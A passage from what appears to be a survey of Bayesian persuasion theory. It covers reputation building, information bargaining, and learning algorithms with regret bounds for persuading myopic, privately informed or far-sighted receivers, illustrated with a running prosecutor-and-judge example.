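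As evidence, Best and Quigley point to a 2002 rule that made American brokerages disclose the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 51 per cent almost immediately and to 42 per cent by the following year, and prices reacted more strongly to the remaining "buy" recommendations. This fits the model, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that the totals embarrassed brokers.

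The seller could not have solved the problem with a quota of "buy" recommendations. Unless he is very patient, he would use the whole quota on the first customers, and those customers would know he was doing so.

### Imitating an honest principal

A principal can also build a reputation when receivers are uncertain about his character. If they think he may be someone who always follows a certain rule, a patient principal can profit by following that rule until they expect it of him.

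A principal who cannot commit to a disclosure rule can try to build a reputation for following one. This is harder when receivers never learn what he knew, because they can then check only how often he sends each message. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) shows that he can still get his commitment payoff if receivers can statistically distinguish the types of principal they might face, and if the rule he imitates is the only optimal way for him to match messages to states, given how often each message and each state occurs.

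The prosecutor's rule does not meet the second condition, because he does not care which 60 defendants he calls guilty. Even a small penalty for lying would change this. He would then prefer to name all 30 guilty defendants first and as few innocent ones as possible, as the 3/7 rule requires.

Many of these arrangements rely on the threat that communication will break down after a violation. If both sides benefit from communicating, they may prefer to forgive the violation and start again. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an adviser and a decision-maker who face a new, independent problem each time. The decision-maker can get her best possible payoff in some equilibrium, but no payoffs close to it survive if the two can renegotiate. The efficient equilibria that survive typically involve a compromise between the two players.

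### When the receiver can bind herself

*Information Bargaining* treats long-term persuasion as a negotiation, because the receiver may be able to commit too. If the two players fail to agree on a disclosure rule and a response to it, the outcome is babbling, which either can impose. According to the paper, the standard model gives the principal both the information and the first offer, which are separate advantages.

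The courtroom example shows how much the second advantage is worth:

| Who can commit | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 70% |
| Only the judge | 0 | 70% |
| Only the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |
| Both, prosecutor first | 60% | 70% |
| Both, judge first | 30% | 100% |

In a single case, the judge gains nothing from commitment if only she can commit. Whatever she promises to do after each report, the prosecutor will make the report most likely to lead to a conviction. If he can commit as well, she can announce first that she will acquit everyone unless he commits to uncovering the whole truth. He accepts because he prefers a 30 per cent conviction rate to no convictions.

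If neither goes first, they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over babbling. If the prosecutor's rule produces a conviction rate c between 0.3 and 0.6, he gains c and the judge's accuracy rises by 0.6 − c. The product c(0.6 − c) is largest at c = 0.3, which is full disclosure, so they would again agree on it.

*Information Bargaining* tests the argument by having language models play such games, with the total gain fixed at 2/3. With OpenAI's o3, when the same player always made the offers, that player got 0.66 on average. When the players took turns, the one whose offer was accepted got 0.49 in the persuasion game and 0.40 in ordinary bargaining. An equal split would be 0.33, so taking turns reduced the first-offer advantage in the persuasion game by only about half. Each average comes from 12 runs of one model, whose play may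 differ from the equilibrium.

Over many cases, the judge can gain from committing on her own, because she can then credibly enforce a quota on convictions. She would not choose the 60 convictions per 100 cases that the prosecutor wants. If she allows 30, and he slightly dislikes lying and doesn't care when the convictions come, he will name the guilty defendants as they appear. The number of guilty defendants varies between blocks of 100 cases, so she still makes mistakes, but about 96 per cent of her verdicts are correct.

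## When the principal does not know the system

The judge in the last example could set her quota at 30 convictions because she knew how many guilty defendants to expect. In the models so far, the players know the prior, the payoffs and, if the state changes over time, its transition rule. A principal who has to learn these while persuading the receiver will make mistakes, and some small mistakes lead to large losses.

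### Why small errors are dangerous

The prosecutor's usual experiment failed when the judge's prior was 0.29 instead of 0.30. It also fails if the prosecutor believes that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty but the judge knows the true figure is 28 per cent. The prosecutor then wins no convictions, whereas the best experiment for a prior of 0.28 would have led to convictions in 56 per cent of cases.

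The prosecutor loses little if he makes the opposite mistake and underestimates the prior. If he designs the experiment for a prior of 0.28 and the truth is 0.30, a "guilty" result raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.524, so she still convicts. She convicts in 57.2 per cent of cases instead of 60, which lowers his payoff by 0.028.

The difference arises because the best experiment leaves the judge exactly indifferent, so she acquits if the prosecutor overestimates the prior even slightly. A prosecutor who knows only that the prior is within ε of 0.3 can guard against this by designing for 0.3 − ε. If the prior is in fact 0.3, this caution lowers the probability of conviction by ε ÷ (0.7 + ε), which is roughly proportional to ε.

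### Learning the prior in a repeated problem

The usual measure of what a learning principal loses is his regret. If V* is the most he could earn per period if he knew the missing facts, his regret after T periods is

T × V* − (his total payoff so far).

When regret grows more slowly than T, his average loss per period shrinks towards zero.

The principal's payoff also depends on whether receivers obey him. Some papers require that, with high probability, every recommendation he makes is worth following. Others allow violations of obedience and add up, over all periods, the amount the receiver could expect to gain by taking her best action instead of the recommended one.

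*Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021) studies a one-period problem that repeats T times with a myopic receiver. Each period's state is drawn independently from the same prior, which neither player knows. The principal sees every state and estimates the prior from how often each state has occurred. He keeps a set of candidate priors around this estimate, large enough to contain the true one with high probability. He considers only experiments whose recommendations the receiver should follow under every candidate, and picks the one that would earn him the most if his estimate were correct. At the start, every prior is a candidate, so he recommends the receiver's best action in every state.

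After t periods, the error in the estimate is of order 1/√t. Zu and colleagues prove that the loss from caution is at most proportional to the size of the candidate set. Summing 1/√t over T periods gives about 2√T, but the candidate set has to be a little wider than the error to be safe in all periods at once, which raises the regret to order √(T log T). Zu and colleagues also construct a problem in which no method can do better than order √T, even with much looser requirements on obedience.

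For example, the prosecutor could design each experiment for a prior three standard errors below his estimate. He would then lose about 360 of the 6,000 convictions he could otherwise expect in 10,000 cases. In a million cases he would lose about 3,900 of 600,000, so the share he loses falls from 6 per cent to 0.65 per cent.

The result requires every state to have some minimum probability and every action to be best for the receiver over some range of beliefs. If an action were best at only one belief, the principal could not reliably produce that belief without knowing the prior exactly.

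### Optimism about payoffs, pessimism about obedience

When receivers' actions change the system's state, the principal has more to learn. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, call their model of this problem a Markov persuasion process. As in Gan and colleagues' model, both players see the state, but only the principal sees an extra parameter drawn at random each time. The principal plays T episodes of H steps each, with a new myopic receiver at every step.

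The receivers know the prior over the parameter and their own payoffs. The principal knows their payoffs too, which is plausible for a ride-hailing platform that sets drivers' pay. He does not know the prior, his own payoffs or the transition rule. In each episode, the algorithm, called OP4, does the following:

1. It estimates the prior at each step from past parameters, and draws a region around the estimate whose radius shrinks like √(log(HT) ÷ t) after t episodes.
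2. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates what each combination of state, parameter and action is worth to the principal. To each estimate it adds a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the combination has occurred.
3. In each state, it considers only experiments that the receiver would obey under every prior in the region, and picks the one with the highest estimated value, bonuses included.
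4. It runs the episode and records what happened.

The bonuses make the principal optimistic about actions he has rarely seen. If he overrates an action, he recommends it and learns that it is worth less, and the bonus shrinks. It would be much riskier for him to be optimistic that the receiver will obey, because a receiver who rejects his advice may take an action that earns the principal nothing and moves the system to a bad state.

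The principal can guard against errors in his estimated prior without losing much, because the receiver always obeys under full disclosure. Wu and colleagues assume that, for each action, there is a probability of at least p₀ that the parameter makes it the receiver's best action by a margin of at least D. Suppose the principal follows the best plan for his estimated prior with probability 1 − δ and recommends the receiver's best action with probability δ. Recommending her best action with probability δ adds at least δp₀D to her expected gain from obeying each recommendation. If the estimated prior is off by ε in total across all parameter values, δ = ε ÷ (p₀D) is enough to offset the error. The principal loses at most a share δ of his payoff.

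In the courtroom example, if the prosecutor thinks the prior is 0.30 but it might be 0.28, his error is 0.02 for each state, or 0.04 in total. With p₀ = 0.3 and D = 1, he should reveal the truth in about 13 per cent of cases. He then wins convictions in 56 per cent of cases if the prior is 0.30, and the judge still obeys him if it is 0.28.

With a finite number of states, Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 3/(HT), the regret is of order

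|C| × (|S| × |Ω| × |A|)^(3/2) × H² × √T ÷ (p₀D),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here |S|, |Ω| and |A| are the numbers of states, parameter values and actions, and |C| is the number of public contexts, such as a scheduled concert, that may affect the prior. They prove a similar bound, also of order √T, for systems with too many states to count, as long as a limited number of features describe them.

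The bound gives the right rate of growth but can be very large. With ten states, ten parameter values, ten actions, ten steps and one context, and ignoring hidden constants, it falls below the principal's maximum possible loss only after about ten trillion episodes. Actual losses may be far smaller than the bound.

The assumption about p₀ and D also rules out compromise actions. The lawmaker passes neither reform when she is unsure which one is good, but she would never do so if she knew, so passing neither is never best by any margin once the state is known. Zu and colleagues' condition allows this action because it requires only that the action be best over some range of beliefs.

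### Starting from nothing

Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues (2024) object in *Markov Persuasion Processes* that a principal rarely knows the receivers' payoffs. A streaming service, for instance, does not know how much each viewer would enjoy a film. In their version of the model, neither side initially knows the payoffs, the prior or the transition rule.

A principal who does not know the system can no longer be sure of obedience from the first episode. In the previous model, full disclosure ensured obedience because he knew which action was best for the receiver at each value of the parameter. Here he has to learn this by recommending actions, some of which will be bad for her. Bacchiocchi and colleagues therefore aim to make both the regret and the total violation grow more slowly than T. Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of obedience as well as payoffs, so it allows any plan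 that might be obedient given the data so far.

The results depend on what the principal sees after each episode. With full feedback, he learns what both sides would have earned from every action in the situations that arose. Regret and violation are then both of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. With partial feedback, he learns only the payoffs from the actions that receivers took. A service that always recommends film A finds out how much viewers like A, but not whether they would have preferred B.

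For partial feedback, the algorithm adds an exploration phase. It takes each combination of state, parameter and action in turn and spends N = T^α episodes trying to make it occur as often as possible, using only plans that might still be obedient. These episodes may earn the principal little, so they add regret of order N. They leave an error of order 1/√N in his estimates of the receivers' payoffs, which can cost receivers up to T/√N in total over the remaining episodes. The regret is therefore of order T^α and the violation of order T^(1−α/2), for any α he chooses between 1/2 and 1. With a million episodes, and leaving out constants and logarithms, his options include:

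| α | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3/4 | 31,600 | 5,600 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on both rates at once. Their proof compares two worlds in which only film A earns the service anything. Viewers slightly prefer A in the first world and B in the second. If the difference is 0.01, the service must recommend B about 10,000 times to detect it, and in the first world it loses a payment each time. If the service skips this test and always recommends A, viewers in the second world lose 0.01 on each of a million recommendations, or 10,000 in total.

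These bounds assume that receivers follow every recommendation, including those that are bad for them. Bacchiocchi and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that receivers do not know their own payoffs and that the average violation shrinks to zero. But each receiver acts only once, so one who arrives during the exploration phase gains nothing from the better advice that later receivers get.

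The assumption also changes what regret measures. Suppose the prosecutor mistakes a prior of 0.28 for 0.30. If the judge always obeyed him, the prosecutor would win convictions in 58.9 per cent of cases, more than the 56 per cent he could get with a correct estimate. His regret would be −0.029 per case, and the violation would be 0.029. If the judge instead knows the prior and acts on it, the same experiment has a regret of 0.56 per case. The results therefore suit settings where the receiver knows no more than the principal, and could badly understate the principal's losses when the receiver is better informed.

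A principal may also face many similar problems in succession, like a platform that enters one city after another. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (Turna, Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) shows how he can use what he learned in earlier problems as the starting point for the next. It covers Markov persuasion processes and repeated one-period problems in which he does not know what type of receiver he will face. In the one-period case, if he learns each receiver's type afterwards, his average regret over many problems of m rounds each is of order √(m × Var), where Var measures how much the best strategy varies between problems. If the problems have little in common, he does about as well as if he had started each one from scratch.

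### Receivers who form their own beliefs about the state

In a Markov persuasion process, receivers see the state, so the principal's past advice does not affect their prior. Iyer and colleagues study receivers who cannot see the state, so the principal's plan affects what they believe before he advises them. In their model, the principal knows the transition rule and has nothing to learn about the system.

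Their example has two states, 0 and 1. A receiver earns 1 if her action matches the state, and the principal earns 1 whenever the receiver chooses action 1. Action 0 leaves the state unchanged with probability 0.8, and action 1 switches it with probability 0.8.

If receivers know nothing about the past, the principal can recommend action 1 in every period. The state then keeps switching and spends half the time at 1 in the long run. A receiver who knows only this is indifferent between the actions, so she follows the recommendation, and the principal earns 1 per period.

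Receivers who see the whole history know whether state 1 currently has a probability of 0.8 or 0.2. They always follow a recommendation of action 1 when the probability is 0.8, and the split from the courtroom example gets them to choose action 1 with probability 0.4 when it is 0.2. The probability is 0.8 a fifth of the time, so the principal earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If the receivers' information is one period old, the principal's payoff depends on how much history he uses. Iyer and colleagues calculate that he earns 0.576 if his advice ignores history, 0.772 if it uses one period of history, and 0.811 if it uses four.

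The usual rule for splitting a prior has to change because there is no fixed prior. Iyer and colleagues show that after receivers act on their posteriors and the system moves, the resulting distribution over states must equal the average of those posteriors. Any set of posteriors and weights with this property can arise from a plan that ignores history.

The principal may not know exactly how much receivers remember. If he always recommends action 1, a receiver who knew the state ten periods ago has a belief very close to one half, but she disobeys when it is slightly below one half, like the judge with a prior of 0.28. He can again prevent this with a little caution. If he recommends action 0 one time in twenty when the state is 0, this receiver obeys every recommendation, and he still earns about 0.97 per period.

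A simple plan that ignores history works well when receivers' information is old. Iyer and colleagues show that, for small ε, making such a plan safe at any belief within ε of the long-run distribution reduces the principal's payoff by a fraction at most proportional to ε. The ε he needs shrinks exponentially with the age of the receivers' information, because the system's starting state has less and less effect on its current one.

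### Receivers with other sources

A receiver may also learn about the state from someone other than the principal. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, July 2026) studies a repeated one-period problem in which the receiver has a private source that the principal cannot observe. For example, a shopper may read a review site before deciding whether to buy.

Suppose the judge privately hears a witness, who says "I saw him do it" for 80 per cent of guilty defendants and 40 per cent of innocent ones. If the witness says this, the judge convicts when the prosecutor's result alone would put her probability of guilt at 1/3 or more. If the witness does not, she convicts only when that probability would be at least 3/4. With his usual experiment, the prosecutor aims for a probability of 1/2 and now wins convictions in only 36 per cent of cases. If he knew about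 the witness, he would aim for 1/3 and win convictions in 48 per cent.

The prosecutor can learn about the witness from the verdicts. As he raises the belief that his own result produces, the conviction rate jumps at 1/3 and again at 3/4. For guilty defendants it rises from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1, and for innocent defendants from 0 to 0.4 and then to 1. The positions of the jumps show where the judge changes her mind, and their heights show how often the witness gives each answer.

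With more states, the private signals can divide the set of beliefs into exponentially many regions. Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm searches for jumps along a single line through the set instead of exploring the regions one by one. The line has at most as many jumps as there are private signals. The algorithm then settles on one experiment with a safety margin.

The regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. This result requires that the receiver have only two actions and that the principal know the prior, both players' payoffs and the number of private signals. The number of exploratory rounds stays manageable as the problem grows, but computing the final experiment takes exponential time.

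When the receiver knows the prior and the principal does not, the principal can also learn about it from the receiver's actions. Li and Lin use this to reduce regret to the order of log² T, far below √T. The lower bound that Zu and colleagues prove does not apply here, because their receiver does not know the prior either, so her actions reveal nothing about it.

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) adds an unknown bias in how the receiver updates her beliefs. In some problems, the regret must then grow at least as fast as log T. It is not yet known whether any method can match that rate in general.

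These results cover different kinds of system:

| Work | System | What the principal has to learn | Regret, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zu and colleagues | Repeated one-period problem | The prior | √T |
| Li and Lin | Repeated one-period problem | The receiver's prior | Logarithmic |
| Vurankaya and Topcu | Repeated one-period problem | The receiver's private source | T^(3/4) |
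| Wu and colleagues | Controlled Markov process | The prior, his own payoffs and the transition rule | √T |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues, full feedback | Controlled Markov process | All of these and the receivers' payoffs | √T, with violations of √T |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues, partial feedback | Controlled Markov process | All of these and the receivers' payoffs | T^α, with violations of T^(1−α/2) |

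None of the methods in the table would work in the signal-picking game if the transition rule were unknown. The two methods for controlled systems rely on both players seeing the state and each receiver acting only once.

One open problem that Wu and colleagues list is the case of a single receiver who cares about her long-term payoff. Bernasconi and others studied such a receiver in 2022, in a game where only the prior is unknown. Iyer and colleagues report that no algorithm for this game can guarantee obedience in every round with high probability. A receiver who stays in the game also has a reason to mislead a principal who is learning from her actions.

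## When a long-lived receiver can mislead a learning principal

Suppose the prosecutor faces the same judge in every case and does not know her prior. He can try different investigations and watch when she convicts. If she knows why he is watching, she may acquit someone she thinks is guilty, so that he underestimates her prior and chooses more informative investigations from then on.

Li and Lin study this problem in a model with T periods. In each period, a new state is drawn from the same distribution, which the principal knows. The receiver has her own prior, which may differ from the true distribution and never changes. The principal doesn't know her prior, but he knows both players' payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1. He weights all periods equally, while she discounts the future by a factor γ below one. He announces his whole learning method at the start, and she chooses her best strategy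 against it.

In the paper's example, a company sells access to a language model and charges by the amount of text processed. It wants a business customer to go ahead with every request, while the customer wants to pay only for requests the model can handle. The company does not know how reliable the customer thinks the model is.

### Searching for her prior

First suppose the judge answers honestly, meaning that she does what is best for her in the current case. The prosecutor uses investigations that call every guilty defendant "guilty" and an innocent one "guilty" with probability x. After a "guilty" report, a judge with prior p convicts if x is at most p ÷ (1 − p). Each verdict therefore rules out some of the priors she might have. If her prior is 0.3, and he knows only that it is at most 0.5, he can run a binary search, which halves the range of x each time:

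| x | Verdict after a "guilty" report | Her prior must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Acquit | Below 0.333 |
| 0.25 | Convict | At least 0.2 |
| 0.375 | Convict | At least 0.273 |
| 0.4375 | Acquit | Below 0.304 |

After ten verdicts, he knows the value of x at which she switches to within 0.001.

With more than two states, the principal sends one signal in only two of them. The receiver's response to that signal depends only on the ratio of the two states' prior probabilities, so he can search for this ratio in the same way. If her best action is the same in both states, he learns nothing from her response and compares each of them with a third state instead. He can reconstruct the whole prior from enough of these ratios.

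### Making lies unprofitable

Now suppose the judge cares about later cases and acquits in the second row of the table. The "guilty" report has raised her belief in guilt to 0.63, so acquitting lowers her chance of a correct verdict by 0.26. But the prosecutor concludes that her prior is below 0.2 and never again calls more than a quarter of innocent defendants "guilty". She then expects to be right at least 82.5 per cent of the time, instead of the 70 per cent she could expect if he knew her prior. Within three more cases, her expected gain in accuracy outweighs the initial loss.

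Li and Lin's remedy is to delay the effect of her answer. The principal records her response the first time the chosen signal appears, then keeps the same experiment in place for another m periods. Only after that does he use her answer to choose the next experiment. The most she can gain from a lie is

γ^(m+1) ÷ (1 − γ),

because it changes nothing until m + 1 periods later. If γ is 0.9, a delay of 34 periods is enough to make the judge's lie unprofitable. A delay of 65 periods deters every lie that costs her more than 0.01.

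The principal must also ignore what the receiver does during the delay. If he used those actions too, she could benefit almost immediately from a lie near the end of the delay.

When an experiment falls very close to the receiver's switching point, she loses almost nothing by lying and may still find it worthwhile. But such a lie shifts the principal's estimate only slightly, and he can make this error as small as he likes by waiting longer.

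The delay requires full commitment by the prosecutor. Once the judge has answered, he would like to use her answer in the next case, and if she expected that, her answer would no longer be reliable.

### From an estimate to a safe experiment

Even when the principal's estimate is very good, the receiver may reject an experiment designed to make her exactly indifferent. Li and Lin therefore adjust the experiment. For each action the principal wants to recommend, he takes the posterior he would have chosen if his estimate were correct and mixes it with a small amount of another belief, at which that action is better than every alternative by some margin D. The new posteriors don't average to the prior, so he occasionally reveals the state to make up the difference.

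If the estimate is off by at most ε in total across the states, the adjusted experiment is obedient and lowers the principal's payoff by at most 6ε ÷ (p₀²D) per period. Here p₀ is a lower bound on the probability the receiver assigns to any state, and the principal must know it in advance. If he searches until ε is p₀²D ÷ (4T), the adjustment lowers his total payoff over the T periods by at most 1.5.

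Nearly all his regret therefore comes from the search. The number of experiments he has to try grows like log T, and so does the delay after each one. Multiplying the two gives regret of order

log² T ÷ (1 − γ).

This grows more slowly than the √T rate of methods that count how often each state occurs, because each step of the binary search halves the error. Counting would not work here anyway, because the frequency of guilty defendants does not reveal what the judge believes.

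The logarithmic rate wins only over long horizons. The figures below apply Li and Lin's settings to the courtroom, with γ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.2, and show √T without constants for comparison:

| Periods (T) | Length of the search | √T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | About 14,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | About 21,000 | 31,600 |

With 10,000 cases, the search would take up the whole horizon. Li and Lin chose these settings so that the proof works for every problem, and a search tuned to the courtroom could probably be much shorter.

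### Exploit first, compensate later

The regret above uses a static benchmark, which is T times the most the principal could earn in a single period if he knew the receiver's prior. Li and Lin also use a dynamic benchmark, the most he could earn over all T periods with full commitment and the same knowledge. He can reach it with a plan that recommends an action each period and permanently stops informing the receiver if she disobeys. As long as she obeys, the plan need not depend on history, because states are independent across periods.

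In the example, the three states have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The receiver earns 1 if her action matches the state and nothing otherwise. The principal earns 1 from action 1, 0.5 from action 2 and nothing from action 3. In a single period, the principal can earn 0.7, and the receiver gets 0.5, the same as she would with no information.

With two periods and a receiver who does not discount the future, the best plan is:

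| | Principal's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1: always recommend action 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Period 2: reveal most of the state | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.5 |

In period 1 she would earn 0.5 by choosing action 3, which is 0.3 more than she earns by obeying. In period 2 the principal recommends the right action in states 1 and 2, and in state 3 he wrongly recommends action 1 only 40 per cent of the time. These recommendations give her 0.3 more than she would get with no information, which is just enough to make her obey in period 1.

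With 20 periods and γ = 0.7, the principal's average is about 0.728. The payoffs now oscillate because he exploits the receiver for a short time, compensates her and starts again. When she is impatient, later compensation must be larger. At γ = 0.7, a reward that arrives three periods late has to be almost three times as large. When γ is below about 0.5, he gains nothing from such promises in this example and does best by repeating the one-period optimum. If she becomes fully patient and the horizon grows, his average approaches the most he could earn while leaving her no worse off than without information, which here is 0.85.

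Learning to match the dynamic benchmark requires a different adjustment. The one described above makes each recommendation safer when the receiver hears it, but it can lower her expected payoff in later periods. She might then refuse a recommendation today that she would otherwise have followed to get that later payoff. Li and Lin solve this by also mixing in some full disclosure, so that no period becomes worse for her. This lowers the principal's payoff by an amount of order √ε per period, so he needs an estimate accurate to about 1/T² instead of 1/T. A binary search needs only about twice as many steps to reach that accuracy, and the regret is still of order log² T ÷ (1 − γ).

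### Why the receiver must be impatient

If the receiver does not discount the future, no delay can deter her from lying. Li and Lin prove that the principal's regret then grows in proportion to T, whatever method he uses.

The proof treats the principal like a seller who does not know how much a buyer will pay. A judge with prior p will tolerate an investigation that calls innocent defendants "guilty" with probability up to p ÷ (1 − p). This limit corresponds to the most the buyer would pay, and the share of innocent defendants the judge convicts corresponds to the price. A patient judge can act throughout as if her prior were lower, just as a patient buyer can keep refusing any price above what a buyer with a lower limit would pay.

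Under any method the prosecutor uses, each possible prior leads to one average conviction rate for guilty defendants and another for innocent ones. These pairs form a menu, and a judge will not choose the pair meant for her if another is better for her. Li and Lin show that for every such menu there is a prior at which the prosecutor loses at least 1/16 per period compared with what he would get if he knew it. When the judge discounts the future, the same argument gives a total loss of at least (γ + γ² + … + γ^T) ÷ 16, which is of order 1 ÷ (1 − γ) over a long horizon. The factor 1 ÷ (1 − γ) in their regret bound is therefore unavoidable, but the proof does not show whether log² T is also unavoidable.

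A patient receiver is therefore good for a principal who knows her prior but bad for one who has to learn it.

### A receiver who learns from experience

Li and Lin's receiver anticipates everything the principal will do. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a receiver who learns which action has worked well after each signal. She does not see the principal's experiment and may not know the prior. In each round, she chooses a response to each signal before the principal picks an experiment. The principal makes no commitment, so this is a game of cheap talk.

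The prosecutor could not win any convictions in the earlier cheap-talk example, but here he can get close to the 60 per cent conviction rate he would achieve with commitment, by using nearly the same 3/7 rule in every case. The judge learns to convict after a "guilty" report because doing so is slightly better on average than acquitting. If he called more innocent people "guilty", she would gradually learn to acquit.

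How close the prosecutor gets to his full-commitment payoff depends on the judge's regret, the amount she could have gained by always answering each signal with the best fixed action for that signal. If her average regret per round is δ, he can use a fixed experiment to guarantee himself that payoff minus an amount of order √δ. The square root appears because, when a "guilty" report leaves her only slightly in favour of conviction, acquitting lowers her payoff only slightly but loses him an entire conviction. If δ is 0.001, for example, she can hold his conviction rate down to about 55 per cent, whatever fixed experiment he uses.

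Some learners also allow the principal to earn much more than he could with commitment. Lin and Chen's example has two equally likely states and three actions. The table gives the principal's payoff first and the receiver's second. (Lin and Chen's own table has −2 for the principal from action M in state A, but their calculation uses 0.)

| | Action L | Action M | Action R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0, 0.01 | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
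| State B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The principal can earn at most 0 against a receiver who responds optimally to a known experiment. To earn more, he would need her to choose R when B is more likely than A, but she prefers M at those beliefs.

Now suppose the receiver always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far in rounds with the signal she has just received. The game lasts 4,000 rounds. In the first half, the principal sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B, and she learns to play L after signal 1 and M after signal 2. In the second half, he swaps the signals, sending signal 2 in state A and signal 1 in state B.

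Signal 1 now means state B. L's total after signal 1 is about 10 at this point and falls by 1 each time she uses it, so she drops it after about ten rounds. M would now be right, but its total after signal 1 is still about −1,000 because of the first half, so she chooses R. The principal earns 2 each time she does, or about 0.5 per round over the whole game. After signal 2 she keeps choosing M, whose total stays positive almost until the end.

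She has no regret by the usual measure, because she earned about 0 in total and no fixed response to either signal would have earned her more. But if she had replaced R with M each time she chose it after signal 1, she would have gained almost 1,000. Swap regret is a stricter measure that counts such missed gains. Lin and Chen prove that if the receiver's average swap regret is δ, the principal can exceed his full-commitment payoff by at most an amount of order δ, even if he knows her learning method and changes his experiments over time.

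This protection applies only to a receiver with no private information. Lin and Chen note that in games such as auctions, where the learning player has private information, the other player can sometimes exploit even a learner with low swap regret.

### Training both players together

The receiver's actions do not affect the next state in either of these models. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023; not the same Li and Lin as above) defines a Markov signaling game in which they do. In every period, the principal sees the whole state while the receiver sees only part of it. He sends a signal, she acts, and the next state depends on the current one and her action. Both players use reinforcement learning, repeatedly playing the game and adjusting their behaviour towards whatever raised their total payoff.

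Two such learners easily end up babbling, because the principal's early signals are almost random and the receiver learns to ignore them. The principal then has no reason to make them informative.

Lin and colleagues change the principal's learning rule in two ways. The first, which they call the signaling gradient, adjusts his experiment σ in the direction of the average of

W(x, a) × [∇ log σ(m | x, o) + ∇ log ρ(a | o, m)].

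W(x, a) is the principal's expected total payoff if the receiver takes action a in state x, o is the part of the state she sees, and ρ is her rule for choosing actions. ∇ is the effect of a small change in the experiment's parameters. The first term in the brackets makes signals that led to good results more likely. The second term is meant to account for how the signal changes her action, and the principal needs access to ρ during training to compute it.

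The second change is a penalty for signals she would be better off misreading. For any two signals m and m′, the principal's experiment should satisfy

Σ d(x) × σ(m | x, o) × [ρ(a | o, m) − ρ(a | o, m′)] × W^B(x, a) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over states x and actions a, d(x) is how often state x occurs, and W^B is the receiver's expected total payoff. In words, when he sends m, her usual response to m should serve her at least as well as her usual response to m′. This extends obedience to signals that are not recommendations. A receiver who ignores all signals satisfies the condition trivially, so Lin and colleagues suggest also requiring the receiver to gain at least a small positive amount overall.

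They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a professor recommends students to a company. One third of students are strong. The company gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, and the professor gains 1 from every hire. This is the courtroom problem with a prior of 1/3. Lin and colleagues work out three reference outcomes, and the training methods reached different ones:

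| Outcome | Professor's payoff | Company's payoff | Methods that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters carry no information | 0 | 0 | Ordinary reinforcement learning and the signaling gradient, both without the penalty |
| Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 | DIAL, an earlier method for players with shared goals |
| The professor's best letters | Just under 2/3 | Just above 0 | Both learning rules with the penalty |

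The signaling gradient alone still led to babbling here, and adding the penalty prevented it. The penalty also partly substitutes for commitment, because it stops the professor from overpraising weak students even when this would get more of them hired at the time. A stronger penalty or a larger required gain for the company made the letters more honest.

In the second task, the receiver moves around a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 grid for 50 steps. She wants to collect green apples, and the principal wants her to collect red ones. She sees only her own position, while he sees everything and sends her a signal about locations. Whenever she reaches an apple, a new one appears at random, and both players lose points according to their distance from their own apple. Her moves therefore determine the next state, unlike the company's hiring decisions. In this task the signaling gradient did matter, and the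 principal earned the most when he used it together with the penalty. He earned less when the receiver could see more of the grid herself.

Although this receiver maximises her total payoff, she does not try to influence what the principal learns. Lin and colleagues point out that a company could refuse to hire anyone for a while, even when the letters are worth following, to push the professor towards honesty. They leave such receivers to future work. *Information Bargaining*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a simple rule of this kind, in which the receiver ignores the principal's signals unless she accepts how his announced experiment divides the payoffs. The judge who held out for the whole truth in the earlier bargaining example used such a rule.

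### When her answers also move the system

Li and Lin's search relies on the state being drawn afresh each period. In a controlled Markov process, a far-sighted receiver's action reveals her belief less directly. In the three-period machine example, the operator's first choice depended on both her belief and what she expected to learn later. To infer her belief from that choice, the manufacturer would also have to work out what she expects to learn from him.

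Delaying the use of her answers would not be enough either. Delay postpones her benefit from influencing the principal, but a misleading action may also benefit her through the system itself, as a repair does by improving the machine. Her actions can also destroy the evidence of her original prior. After a repair, she is certain that the machine is good, whatever she believed before, so further experiments cannot reveal that prior. The principal then needs to know how quickly she thinks the machine will break down, but Li and Lin's method does not estimate beliefs about transitions.

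Lin and Chen's guarantees have a similar problem. The receiver's regret is measured against what other actions would have earned in the same rounds, but in a controlled system those actions would have led to different states. The grid experiments include a system whose state changes, but there is no proof that training converges or that the result is close to optimal.

None of these works therefore bounds the regret of a principal who must learn the transition rule or the receiver's beliefs while a far-sighted receiver controls the system. Such a bound would also need a benchmark that the principal can compute, but Bernasconi and colleagues' algorithm for a known system assumes that the receiver tolerates slightly bad advice.
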